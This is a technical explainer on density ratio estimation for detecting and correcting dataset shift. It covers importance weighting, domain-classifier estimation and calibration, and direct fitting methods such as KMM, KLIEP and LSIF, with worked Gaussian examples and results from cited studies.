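# Density ratio estimation for detecting and correcting dataset shift

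## What the density ratio is and why it serves both detection and correction

Density ratio estimation is a family of statistical methods that use samples from two populations to estimate how much more common each possible value is in one than in the other. In machine learning, the populations are usually a model's training data and the data it processes after deployment. A difference between the two is called dataset shift, and it can raise the model's error well above the level its developers measured in training.

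A team in this situation has training examples that each pair an input x, such as an email or a medical record, with a label y, such as "spam" or a diagnosis. From deployment it has plenty of inputs but few labels or none, because an expert has to provide the label or the outcome isn't known yet. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of autonomous cars trained in good weather that must also work in bad weather. The cars' cameras may record hours of rain in the first week, but human annotators have to label those scenes, so the team can see that the inputs have changed long before it can measure the effect on the model's error.

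### The ratio and the kinds of shift

Let p(x) be the density of the inputs in training and q(x) their density in deployment. A density is probability per unit of x; where the inputs fall into categories, the proportion in each category takes its place. The density ratio is

r(x) = q(x) / p(x).

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines the density ratio the same way, with "test" in place of "deployment". More mathematical papers, such as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), call it the Radon–Nikodym derivative of the deployment distribution with respect to the training distribution. Suppose rainy scenes make up 5% of training images and 20% of deployment images. Then r is 4 for a rainy scene and 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, for a dry one.

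The ratio compares only the inputs, but a model's error depends on inputs and labels together. Researchers therefore classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but p(y|x), the distribution of the label given the input, stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model uses a person's recent smoking habits to predict their risk of lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, but not the risk associated with a given habit.

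In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of the input given the label, p(x|y), does not. A spam filter faces label shift when spam grows from a third of incoming mail to two thirds, while spam and legitimate messages each look the same as before. Storkey calls this prior probability shift, and Kimura and Hino call it target shift.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). A model that predicts a house's sale price from its size and location will overestimate it after a sharp rise in mortgage rates, because the same house now sells for less.

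Real data often mix these kinds of shift. In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing breast cancer that is trained on data from a screening programme. The women who attend are mostly middle-aged, so their ages do not match those of the general population. Most of them had also been screened in the preceding three years, so the sample contains few diseased cases, which Huang and colleagues count as a bias in p(y|x).

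### A ratio of 1 everywhere means that the inputs agree

The ratio r can be used to detect shift because r(x) = 1 at every x exactly when q(x) = p(x) at every x. If the true ratio differs from 1 on a set of inputs with positive probability, then the two input distributions differ.

As long as the training data cover all the inputs that occur in deployment, r averages 1 over the training distribution, because the integral of p(x) · q(x)/p(x) is the integral of q(x), which is 1. So if some inputs have become more common, others must have become rarer. In the weather example, the average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84, which is 1 up to rounding. The spread of r around 1 can therefore measure the size of the shift. An estimate of r from finite samples will never equal 1 exactly, even when nothing has changed, so detection in practice needs a statistical test.

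A departure of r from 1 is evidence that the inputs have changed, but it doesn't show why. The smoking ban and the rise in spam both move r away from 1, the second because words typical of spam become more common across all mail. Concept shift can occur without any change in r. If the same kinds of houses come to market before and after the rise in mortgage rates, r stays at 1 while the price model's error grows. A test on inputs alone cannot detect that failure, however much data it uses.

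### The reweighting identity

For correction, the same ratio turns an average over training data into an average over deployment data. Let f be a model and let ℓ(f(x), y) be its loss on one example, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, such as the squared difference between prediction and label. The team wants the average loss in deployment, E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)], but its labelled examples come from the training distribution. It multiplies each example's loss by r(x) before averaging:

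E_p[r(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] = ∬ (q(x)/p(x)) ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) p(x) dy dx = ∬ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) q(x) dy dx = E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

Cancelling p(x) at the second equals sign is valid only if p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is positive. In other words, the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs where its density is positive, must contain the support of the deployment distribution. Suppose 10% of deployment scenes contain snow but no training scene does. The weighted average then includes the losses on the other 90% but omits the losses on snowy scenes. No choice of weights can fix this, because there are no snowy training examples to weight.

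The last equality replaces q(y|x), the distribution of the label given the input in deployment, with p(y|x). This requires the two to be equal, which is the defining condition of covariate shift. If they differ, the weighted average is the loss the model would have on the new inputs if the old relation between input and label still held. For the house prices, it would accurately estimate the error at last year's prices.

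Huang and colleagues derive the identity from a more general one, which shows why the second condition is needed. The general identity weights each loss by q(x, y)/p(x, y), the ratio of the joint densities. It requires only the support condition, now applied to inputs and labels jointly, and the labels may follow any new pattern within that support. This weight factors into r(x) times q(y|x)/p(y|x), and a team without labels from deployment cannot estimate the second factor. Under covariate shift that factor equals 1, so the weight reduces to r(x), which depends only on the inputs.

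To check this with the weather example, suppose the model's average loss is 0.5 on rainy scenes and 0.1 on dry ones. The overall average is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12 in training and 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.18 in deployment. Multiplying the rainy training losses by 4 and the dry ones by 0.80/0.95 before averaging also gives 0.18.

Since the identity holds for any fixed model, the team can also compare candidate models by their weighted loss, or train a new model to minimise it. The latter is called importance-weighted training, and the estimated ratio at a training example is that example's importance weight. Even if the relation between input and label has not changed, retraining helps when the model is too simple to capture that relation everywhere. For example, the straight line that best fits a curve depends on where along the curve the inputs lie, and the weights shift the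 fit towards the part where deployment inputs are concentrated.

In the collection of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shai Ben-David calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts the functions that could have produced the labels. In his example, every training label is 1 and every deployment label is 0. A single labelling function could produce both sets of labels if it equals 1 on all the training inputs and 0 on all the deployment inputs. The support condition excludes this example, but a finite sample cannot establish that the condition holds, because an input with continuous features almost never occurs twice. Anyone who reweights therefore also assumes that labels vary smoothly enough for nearby training examples to be informative about new inputs.

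### A Gaussian example

A case with known densities makes the behaviour of r easy to follow. Let the training inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the deployment inputs follow N(m, 1), so that m is the size of the shift. The normalising constants cancel in the ratio and the exponents subtract:

r(x) = exp(−(x − m)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(mx − m²/2).

For m = 1 the values are as follows.

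| x | p(x) | q(x) | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.242 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.399 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.242 | 4.48 |

The ratio is 1 at x = 0.5, halfway between the two means, where the densities are equal. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the ratio by e, about 2.72. Inputs near −1 have become about 4.5 times rarer, and those near 2 about 4.5 times more common.

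Both densities are positive at every x, so the support condition holds for every value of m. But r has no upper limit. It is about 12 at x = 3 and about 33 at x = 4. Much of the theory does not cover such a case. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that much of the existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

The density ratio's large values fall where training data are scarce. Take a model that always predicts 0 when the true label is x, so that its squared error is x². Its average loss is 1 in training and 1 + m² in deployment. When m = 1, the deployment loss and the weighted training average are both 2. But more than half of that 2 comes from inputs above x = 2, which make up 16% of the deployment inputs and only 2.3% of the training inputs. The identity assumes infinite data, so with a real training set,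 a small number of examples would determine most of the weighted average.

A larger m makes the shift easier to detect but increases the variance of the weights that should correct it. At m = 3, half of the deployment inputs lie above 3, and a few dozen deployment inputs are enough to see that they did not come from N(0, 1). Only about one training input in 740 lies above 3, so a training set of 1,000 examples contains one or two on average. The weights have very high variance because these few examples have to represent half of the deployment population.

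### Where the idea came from

Reweighting began in physics. In the late 1940s, a group of scientists in the United States was working out how thick shields attenuate neutrons and gamma rays. Few simulated particles get through a thick shield, so importance sampling simulates from a different distribution, in which informative cases are more common, and multiplies each result by the ratio of the original density to the new one. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the classical formulation in a June 1949 paper by Herman Kahn and no published article using the name before 1950. The physicists chose the sampling distribution themselves and could compute the ratio. With dataset shift, both densities are unknown, which causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

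The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied the weights to prediction in a 2000 paper, for which he coined the term "covariate shift". He later wrote, in the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, that statisticians had long known that a sampling mechanism changes the distribution of a sample, and that the weighting was not his main contribution. He focused on a criterion for altering the weights to improve inference.

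According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), early users of the weights estimated p and q separately and divided one by the other. With this approach, small errors in the density estimates can cause large errors in the weights. For example, if the true p(x) is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight doubles. In 2006, Huang and colleagues solved for the weights directly, without estimating either density, by requiring the reweighted training inputs to match the deployment inputs on average in a feature space. Two other direct methods, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure and least-squares importance fitting, appeared by 2009.

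By then, statisticians had been modelling the ratio itself for some years. *Comparing two samples by penalized logistic regression* (2008) traces one such model to Qin and Zhang (1997) and Qin (1998). In this model, log r(x) is linear in its parameters and the densities are otherwise unknown. The Gaussian example fits it exactly, with log r(x) = mx − m²/2. *f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models* (2010) used an estimated ratio to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, so the same estimate came to serve both detection and correction.

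### The order of the steps

A team that works with the density ratio proceeds in this order, and each step answers a question on which the next depends.

1. Estimate r from the training inputs and the deployment inputs. How much more common is each input in deployment?
2. Test whether the estimate departs from 1 by more than chance would produce. Have the inputs changed at all?
3. Measure the overlap, the degree to which training data cover the inputs that occur in deployment. Are there enough training examples in the right places for the weights to be reliable?
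4. Train the model again with each example's loss multiplied by its importance weight. Which model has the lowest loss on the deployment population?
5. Compare the weighted training data with the deployment data, and obtain some labels from deployment if possible. Do the weights account for the shift, or has the relation between input and label changed as well?

If the evidence points to label shift, the fourth step needs different weights, which depend on an example's label instead of its input.

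## Estimating the ratio with a domain classifier

A widely used way to estimate r is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. This domain classifier outputs the probability that an input came from deployment, and a short formula converts that probability into the density ratio. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, credits the approach to Qin, and *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) also cites a 2007 paper by Bickel and colleagues.

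The procedure has four steps.

1. Pool the n_p training inputs with the n_q deployment inputs, leaving out the labels y.
2. Give each input a new label d for its origin: d = 0 for training and d = 1 for deployment.
3. Fit a probabilistic classifier, such as logistic regression or a neural network, to predict d from x. Call its output c(x).
4. Estimate the ratio as (n_p/n_q) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

### Why the odds give the ratio

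In the pooled data, a share n_q/(n_p + n_q) of the inputs comes from deployment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with value x is one of them is

P(d = 1 | x) = n_q q(x) / (n_q q(x) + n_p p(x)).

The probability that it comes from training has the same denominator, with n_p p(x) as the numerator. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the denominator and leaves the odds for deployment:

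P(d = 1 | x) / P(d = 0 | x) = (n_q/n_p) · q(x)/p(x) = (n_q/n_p) · r(x).

Multiplying the odds by n_p/n_q therefore gives r(x). *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives its weights the same way.

Take the Gaussian example with m = 1, and suppose the team has 9,000 training inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs. At x = 1 the densities are 0.242 in training and 0.399 in deployment. The ideal classifier outputs

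(1,000 × 0.399) / (1,000 × 0.399 + 9,000 × 0.242) = 0.155.

The odds are 0.155/0.845, or 0.183. Multiplying by 9 gives 1.65, which matches exp(mx − m²/2). Without the factor of 9, inputs near 1 would appear to have become about five times rarer, although they have become more common.

The factor depends on the samples that the classifier was fitted to. *ODD* (2025), which describes a method for estimating a model's performance under shift, randomly discards inputs from the larger sample until the two are the same size, so the factor is 1. In the example, this would discard 8,000 training inputs. Many software packages can instead weight the two classes equally during fitting, which also makes the factor 1. If the team balances the classes and still multiplies by 9, every weight will be nine times too large.

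On a log scale, the correction adds the constant log(n_p/n_q) to the log odds to give log r(x). In the Gaussian example, log r(x) = x − 0.5, so the log odds are x − 0.5 − log 9, or about x − 2.70. Logistic regression models the log odds as a linear function of its features, so it can represent this ratio exactly. More generally, *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) states that logistic regression gives the right ratio when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal. If the deployment inputs also had a different variance, log r would contain an x² term, and the team would have to add x² as a feature.

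### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 0.8 come from deployment. This is a stricter requirement than putting inputs in the right order. A common measure of ordering is the AUC, the probability that a random deployment input receives a higher output than a random training input. If the samples are balanced, doubling every log odds squares every ratio but doesn't change the order of the inputs or the AUC. With m = 1, the ratio at x = 2 becomes 20.1 instead of 4.48, and at x = −1 it becomes 0.05 instead of 0.22.

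Errors matter most when the output is close to 1. With balanced samples, outputs of 0.990 and 0.995 look almost alike, but they give ratios of 99 and 199. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves an exact identity for this effect. Let c be the true probability, ĉ the classifier's output, r̂ the resulting ratio and ρ the share of deployment inputs in the pool. Then

E_p|r(x) − r̂(x)| = (1/ρ) · E_pool[ |c(x) − ĉ(x)| / (1 − ĉ(x)) ].

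Because of the division by 1 − ĉ(x), an error of 0.005 in the probability adds 50 times as much to the total at an output of 0.99 as at 0.5.

Flexible classifiers fitted to small samples often need recalibration. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, both fitted on held-out inputs whose origin is known. It would correct the classifier above by multiplying its log odds by 0.5. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can apply any non-decreasing function to the outputs, chosen to fit the held-out data.

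Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect of recalibration in an experiment where they knew the true weights. They took a dataset of 13,611 dry beans with 16 features each and trained a model to sort the beans into seven classes. For deployment they drew beans with probability proportional to exp(β t(x)), where t sets the direction of the shift and β its strength. One shift favoured beans the model was certain about, another beans it was uncertain about, and a third beans with high values of a single feature. They fitted the domain classifier to 500 beans from the original population and 1,000 from the shifted one.

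The table gives results for β = 1, averaged over 80 draws. "Weight error" is the mean squared error of the weights after normalisation. "Bias" is the weighted estimate of the model's error rate minus its true error rate. The true error rate was 0.023, 0.274 and 0.072 under the three shifts.

| Domain classifier | Certain beans: weight error | Certain beans: bias | Uncertain beans: weight error | Uncertain beans: bias | One feature: weight error | One feature: bias |
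|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 2.05 | +0.010 | 3.17 | −0.081 | 3.30 | −0.011 |
| Boosting with Platt scaling | 0.28 | +0.041 | 2.27 | −0.121 | 0.61 | +0.009 |
| Boosting with early stopping | 0.35 | +0.032 | 2.20 | −0.110 | 0.35 | +0.003 |
| Logistic regression | 0.37 | +0.043 | 2.82 | −0.165 | 0.09 | −0.001 |

Under the shift towards certain beans, Platt scaling cut the weight error from 2.05 to 0.28. The rank correlation between estimated and true weights stayed at 0.61, so the improvement came from the size of the weights, not their order.

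Yet the estimated error rate became less accurate under two of the three shifts. In both cases it moved towards 0.087, the model's unweighted error rate, so the calibrated weights corrected too little. Meghrazi and Li explain that the estimate depends only on the share of the total weight on misclassified beans, whereas the weight error counts all beans. Calibration makes the weights more accurate on average but doesn't guarantee a better estimate of any particular quantity.

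Logistic regression did best under the one-feature shift, where log r is linear in the features. It did worst at estimating the error rate under the shift towards uncertain beans, where log r is not linear in the features.

### Fitting on one part of the data and predicting on another

The domain classifier has usually learned from the same training inputs that need weights. A flexible classifier can memorise that these inputs came from the training data and give them a probability near 0 of coming from the test data. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) describes the result as overconfident predictions and importance weights that are too small. A random forest can output exactly 0, which removes the example from the weighted data, or exactly 1, which makes the odds infinite.

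Cross-fitting avoids this. The team splits the pooled data into, say, five parts, fits the classifier on four and predicts on the fifth, then repeats this until every input has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. Platt scaling can use the same held-out predictions. Records that describe the same patient or object should all go into the same part. Meghrazi and Li grouped their data this way because their sampling could draw the same bean several times.

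Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients or otherwise limits the classifier's flexibility, also reduces overconfidence. ODD stops training when the loss on held-out data has not fallen for ten iterations in a row. Too much regularisation pulls every output towards the overall share of deployment inputs, and every weight towards 1. The held-out logistic loss is a reasonable guide to the right amount, since the true probabilities minimise its expected value. (Logistic loss is one of a family of losses from which one can recover the ratio.)

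The team can quickly check the estimated weights by averaging them over held-out training inputs. The average should be about 1, as it is for r. If the team forgets the factor of 9 in the Gaussian example, the average is about 0.11. Many pipelines divide the weights by their average, which cancels the sample-size factor, so the team has to run this check before that division.

Passing the check is weak evidence that individual weights are correct, because a weight of 1 for every input also passes. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, warn that normalising the ratio does not correct a classifier's bias in particular regions. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) notes that a classifier-based ratio generally leaves some feature averages unmatched. In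 the weather example, weights with an average of 1 might raise the share of rainy scenes from 5% to 12% when it should be 20%. Comparing the two samples again after weighting can reveal such a gap.

### Which features to give the classifier

The classifier can take as input the raw data, features learned by a neural network, or the outputs of the model whose error the team wants to estimate. Raw data omits nothing, but a ratio over thousands of pixels is hard to estimate from a few thousand images. A lower-dimensional summary makes estimation easier but may leave out part of the shift.

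If the classifier receives only a summary of x, its odds give the density ratio of that summary, which is the average of r(x) over training inputs with that summary. Suppose the team describes each road scene only by the hour of day, and rain is equally likely at every hour. Rain has risen from 5% to 20% of scenes, but the distribution of hours hasn't changed, so every weight is 1. The weighted estimate of the loss stays at 0.12, although the true loss in deployment is 0.18.

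In this example, the relation between the full input and the label has not changed, but the average loss at any given hour has risen because more of the scenes are rainy. Covariate shift in the full input has become concept shift in the summary, and weights based on the summary cannot correct it.

Such weights can also look better than they are on a common diagnostic, the effective sample size. This is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted sample, and it is highest when all weights are equal, as they are here. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which estimates ratios between ad-selection policies, notes that the diagnostic is reliable only if the features preserve the differences between the policies.

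The ratio can safely be estimated from a summary of the input if the rest of the input has no bearing on the label once the summary is known. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* assumes that a sufficient summary exists and estimates the ratio on a learned version of it. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) fits logistic regression to an audio model's embeddings, the vectors it computes from each recording, to weight a small labelled subset so that it represents the whole deployment pool.

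Meghrazi and Li compared weights based on an image model's embeddings with weights based on its ten class scores in sorted order. They tested two models, with embeddings of 320 and 128 dimensions, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. They used the weights to estimate how often the true label fell outside the model's top one, two or three guesses. The weights based on class scores gave more accurate estimates in 71 of 90 settings.

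Even so, the score-based estimate was too low in 62 of the 90. A model can remain confident on a corrupted image that it misclassifies, in which case its scores don't reveal the shift. Using an old model's scores to train a new one is also riskier, because the scores may omit information that the old model didn't use.

With few features, a small sample can be enough. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps. A separate verifier model scores each step. At each step, logistic regression on the scores so far estimates the density ratio between runs that end in a wrong answer and runs that end in a right one. A few hundred calibration examples were enough to control false alarms and to detect more failed runs than the alternatives across six datasets. Controlling false alarms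 doesn't require an accurate ratio, however, because *E-valuator* sets the alarm threshold on a separate part of the data.

### Giveaway features

Sometimes a feature identifies the origin of an input but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose every training record dates from before 1 March and every deployment record from after it, or all training images are PNG files and all deployment images are JPEGs. A classifier that receives the date or the file format can separate the training and deployment data almost perfectly.

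Once the date is part of the input, the weights are useless because no training record resembles any deployment record, and the true ratio is 0 at every training input. The classifier outputs a value near 0 for all of them. If these outputs are nearly equal, dividing by their average makes every weight about 1, which leaves the data effectively unweighted. If they vary between, say, 0.001 and 0.004, some examples receive four times the weight of others, possibly because of noise alone. The classifier is also unlikely to use rain or any other relevant difference, since the date already predicts each record's origin.

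Learned features can also reveal which sample an input came from. In one of Meghrazi and Li's tests, a change in image contrast let a classifier separate the embeddings of clean and altered photographs with an AUC of 0.96, but the image model misclassified only 7.2% of the altered ones. JPEG compression was harder to detect but led to higher error rates, 12.1% and 14.7% at two severity levels. How easily a classifier separates two samples can serve as a test for shift, but it doesn't measure how much the shift harms the model's performance.

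Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had a similar problem with LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. They wanted to recalibrate a judge's probabilities on one kind of task, such as mathematics, for use on another, such as writing code. Each domain classifier had 24 texts from the first task and 16 from the second, and its features were weighted counts of the words and word pairs in the questions. The classifiers' median AUC was 1.0. After clipping, the weights were almost uniform, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. Weighting left the judges' average squared error at 0.362.

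In a synthetic test with a known ratio, the same method reduced that error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. Afrin and Shihab therefore attribute the failure to a lack of overlap between the question texts in the features they used. They did not use cross-fitting, and the 40 texts contain far more than 40 distinct words, so overfitting may explain some of the perfect separation.

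A team can look for features that reveal which sample a record came from by fitting the domain classifier to one feature at a time and examining those that separate the samples best. It can then remove the revealing information, for example by deleting a date or saving all images in one format, and fit the classifier again. Removing this information is safe only if it has no bearing on the label once the other features are known. If the relation between input and label changes over time, deleting the date hides that change without correcting it.

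A team also should not delete a feature just because it separates the samples well. In the Gaussian example with m = 3, x alone gives an AUC of 0.98. If the label depends on x, deleting x would make every weight 1 and leave the whole shift uncorrected.

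## Fitting the ratio directly

A domain classifier estimates a probability, which is then converted into a ratio. Direct methods skip this conversion and fit the ratio, or the weights, to the two samples. They were also designed to avoid estimating p and q separately.

### Why dividing two density estimates goes wrong

Early users of the weights divided one density estimate by the other, q̂(x)/p̂(x). Such estimates commonly come from kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on every data point and averages the bumps.

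Errors in the denominator matter most where p is small. In the Gaussian example with m = 1, the densities at x = 3 are p = 0.0044 and q = 0.0540, so the ratio is 12.2. If p̂ is 0.002 too low, the estimated ratio is 22.2, and if p̂ is 0.002 too high, the estimated ratio is 8.4. At x = 0, where p is 0.399, the same errors change the ratio by less than 0.004.

Smoothing adds a bias that more data cannot remove unless the bumps also get narrower. Bumps of width 0.5 raise the variance from 1 to 1.25 on average in both samples. With more data, the estimated ratio then approaches exp((x − 0.5)/1.25), which is 7.4 at x = 3, where the true ratio is 12.2.

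With many features, the density estimates become poor. In *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009) appeal to Vapnik's principle of avoiding density estimation because it is often harder than the task it is meant to serve. The ratio can be simple even when both densities are complicated. For example, the density of road-scene images has no manageable formula, but if only the share of rainy scenes has changed, the ratio takes two values, 4 and 0.84.

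### Kernel mean matching

By the reweighting identity, weighting the training data by the true ratio makes the average of every feature equal its deployment average. Huang and colleagues introduced kernel mean matching (KMM) in 2006 to find weights with this property.

The features come from the Gaussian kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. With unlimited data, only the true ratio matches all the kernel averages. With n_p training inputs x_i and n_q deployment inputs x′_j, KMM finds the weights w_i that minimise

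½ Σ_i Σ_k w_i w_k K(x_i, x_k) − (n_p/n_q) Σ_i Σ_j w_i K(x_i, x′_j),

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and an average weight within ε of 1.

The first term grows when heavily weighted training inputs lie close together. The second lowers the objective when weight is placed on training inputs that have many deployment inputs nearby. A training input therefore receives a large weight if it has many deployment inputs and few other training inputs nearby. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so a standard solver finds the global minimum.

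The bounds may restrict the weights very little. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* followed the original paper and set B = 1,000 and ε = (√n_p − 1)/√n_p. With 100 training inputs, ε is 0.9, so the average weight can range from 0.1 to 1.9.

Choosing σ is a more serious difficulty. The original form of KMM assigns weights only to the training inputs it was fitted on, so the team cannot test a choice of σ on held-out data. Many users set σ to the median distance between inputs, but Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues see no strong justification for this rule.

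### KLIEP

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a function, r̂(x) = Σ_l α_l φ_l(x), where the φ_l are fixed non-negative features and the α_l are coefficients. Multiplying the training density by r̂ gives an estimate r̂(x)p(x) of the deployment density. KLIEP minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to this estimate, which is the average over deployment inputs of the log of one density divided by the other:

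E_q[log(q(x)/(r̂(x)p(x)))] = E_q[log r(x)] − E_q[log r̂(x)].

The first term on the right does not depend on r̂, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log r̂ over the deployment inputs. Without a constraint, doubling r̂ would always raise that average, so KLIEP requires r̂ to average 1 over the training inputs. The coefficients must be non-negative, which keeps r̂ from going below 0.

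The problem is concave, and a simple algorithm solves it by alternating between a gradient ascent step and a correction that restores the constraints. Many coefficients usually end up at exactly 0. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues used Gaussian kernels as the features, centred on up to 100 randomly chosen deployment inputs. They chose deployment inputs as centres because the ratio tends to be large where those inputs are common, and a sum of kernels needs more kernels where the function is large.

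Another version of KLIEP makes log r̂ linear in the features instead. In the Gaussian example with the single feature x, the constraint gives r̂(x) = exp(θx − θ²/2). The average of log r̂ over deployment inputs is θm − θ²/2, which is highest at θ = m, where r̂ equals the true ratio. The maximum, m²/2, is the KL divergence of deployment from training, so the fit also estimates the size of the shift. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) relates this version to the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses the KL divergence as the maximum of E_q[f(x)] − log E_p[exp f(x)] over functions f.

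### Least-squares fitting

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimises half the average squared error of r̂ over the training distribution:

½E_p[(r̂(x) − r(x))²] = ½E_p[r̂(x)²] − E_p[r̂(x)r(x)] + ½E_p[r(x)²].

The last term is a constant. The middle term contains the unknown r, but by the reweighting identity E_p[r̂(x)r(x)] equals E_q[r̂(x)]. What remains is

J(r̂) = ½E_p[r̂(x)²] − E_q[r̂(x)],

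and the team can estimate both averages from its samples. If r̂ is again Σ_l α_l φ_l(x), then J = ½αᵀHα − hᵀα. The matrix H comes from the training inputs and contains the average of φ_l(x)φ_k(x) for each pair of features. The vector h comes from the deployment inputs and contains the average of each φ_l(x).

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, give two versions. LSIF requires non-negative coefficients and adds the penalty λ Σ_l α_l, which again makes a quadratic program. Unconstrained LSIF, or uLSIF, drops the requirement and uses the penalty (λ/2) Σ_l α_l². Its solution is a single formula,

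α = (H + λI)⁻¹h,

where I is the identity matrix. Kanamori and colleagues then replace any negative coefficient with 0. Their kernels are never negative, so the fitted ratio can't be either.

The Gaussian example with m = 1 can be solved by hand for the model r̂(x) = a + bx, whose features are 1 and x, with λ = 0. Under N(0, 1), the averages of 1, x and x² are 1, 0 and 1, so H is the identity matrix. Under N(1, 1), the averages of 1 and x are both 1, so h = (1, 1). The solution is a = b = 1, or r̂(x) = 1 + x.

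Adding x² as a third feature gives r̂(x) = ½ + x + x²/2, which equals (1 + x)²/2.

| x | True ratio | 1 + x | (1 + x)²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 12.18 | 4 | 8 |

The straight line gives 3 at x = 2, where the true ratio is 4.48, and it is negative below x = −1, where 16% of the training inputs lie. A ratio of densities cannot be negative, and training with negative weights would reward a model for large errors on those inputs. The team must therefore clip the values at 0. Replacing negative coefficients would not help, because both coefficients are positive and the negative values come from the feature x. Clipping raises the average weight from 1 to 1.08, so the team should divide the clipped weights by their average.

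With λ = 0, the solution satisfies Hα = h, so the weighted training average of each feature equals its deployment average. Averages of other functions can still be wrong. The loss x² from the earlier example has a deployment average of 2, but the unclipped weights 1 + x give a weighted training average of 1, the same as no weighting. Clipping and rescaling the weights raises it to only 1.22. If x² is included as a feature, the weighted average is exactly 2.

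A positive λ shrinks the coefficients towards 0. In the straight-line example, λ = 0.1 makes both of them 0.91, and the average weight falls to 0.91 as well. This is another reason to rescale the weights.

### One family of losses

KLIEP, LSIF and logistic regression all minimise a Bregman divergence, a measure of error built from a convex function F. For a true ratio r and an estimate r̂ it is

E_p[F(r) − F(r̂) − F′(r̂)(r − r̂)],

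the average gap between F at the true ratio and the tangent to F drawn at the estimate. It is 0 only if r̂ = r. Removing the part that does not depend on r̂ leaves

E_p[F′(r̂)r̂ − F(r̂)] − E_q[F′(r̂)],

which the team can again estimate from the two samples. With F(t) = t²/2 this is J. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, compare four members of the family.

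| Loss | Quantity to minimise | F″(t) | Cost of a small error at ratio 10, relative to ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (LSIF, uLSIF) | ½E_p[r̂²] − E_q[r̂] | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KLIEP) | E_p[r̂] − E_q[log r̂] | 1/t | 0.1 |
| Logistic | E_p[log(1 + r̂)] + E_q[log(1 + 1/r̂)] | 1/(t(1 + t)) | 0.018 |
| Itakura–Saito | E_p[log r̂] + E_q[1/r̂] | 1/t² | 0.01 |

Substituting r̂ = c/(1 − c), where c is a domain classifier's output for balanced samples, turns the logistic row into the ordinary logistic loss, E_p[−log(1 − c)] + E_q[−log c].

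A small error δ at a true ratio t adds about ½F″(t)δ² to the loss, so the second derivative F″ determines which ratios each loss emphasises. Squared error penalises an absolute error of 0.1 equally at every ratio, while the logistic loss penalises it 55 times less at a ratio of 10 than at a ratio of 1. For a relative error of 5%, Itakura–Saito gives the same penalty at every ratio, but squared error penalises it 100 times more at 10 than at 1.

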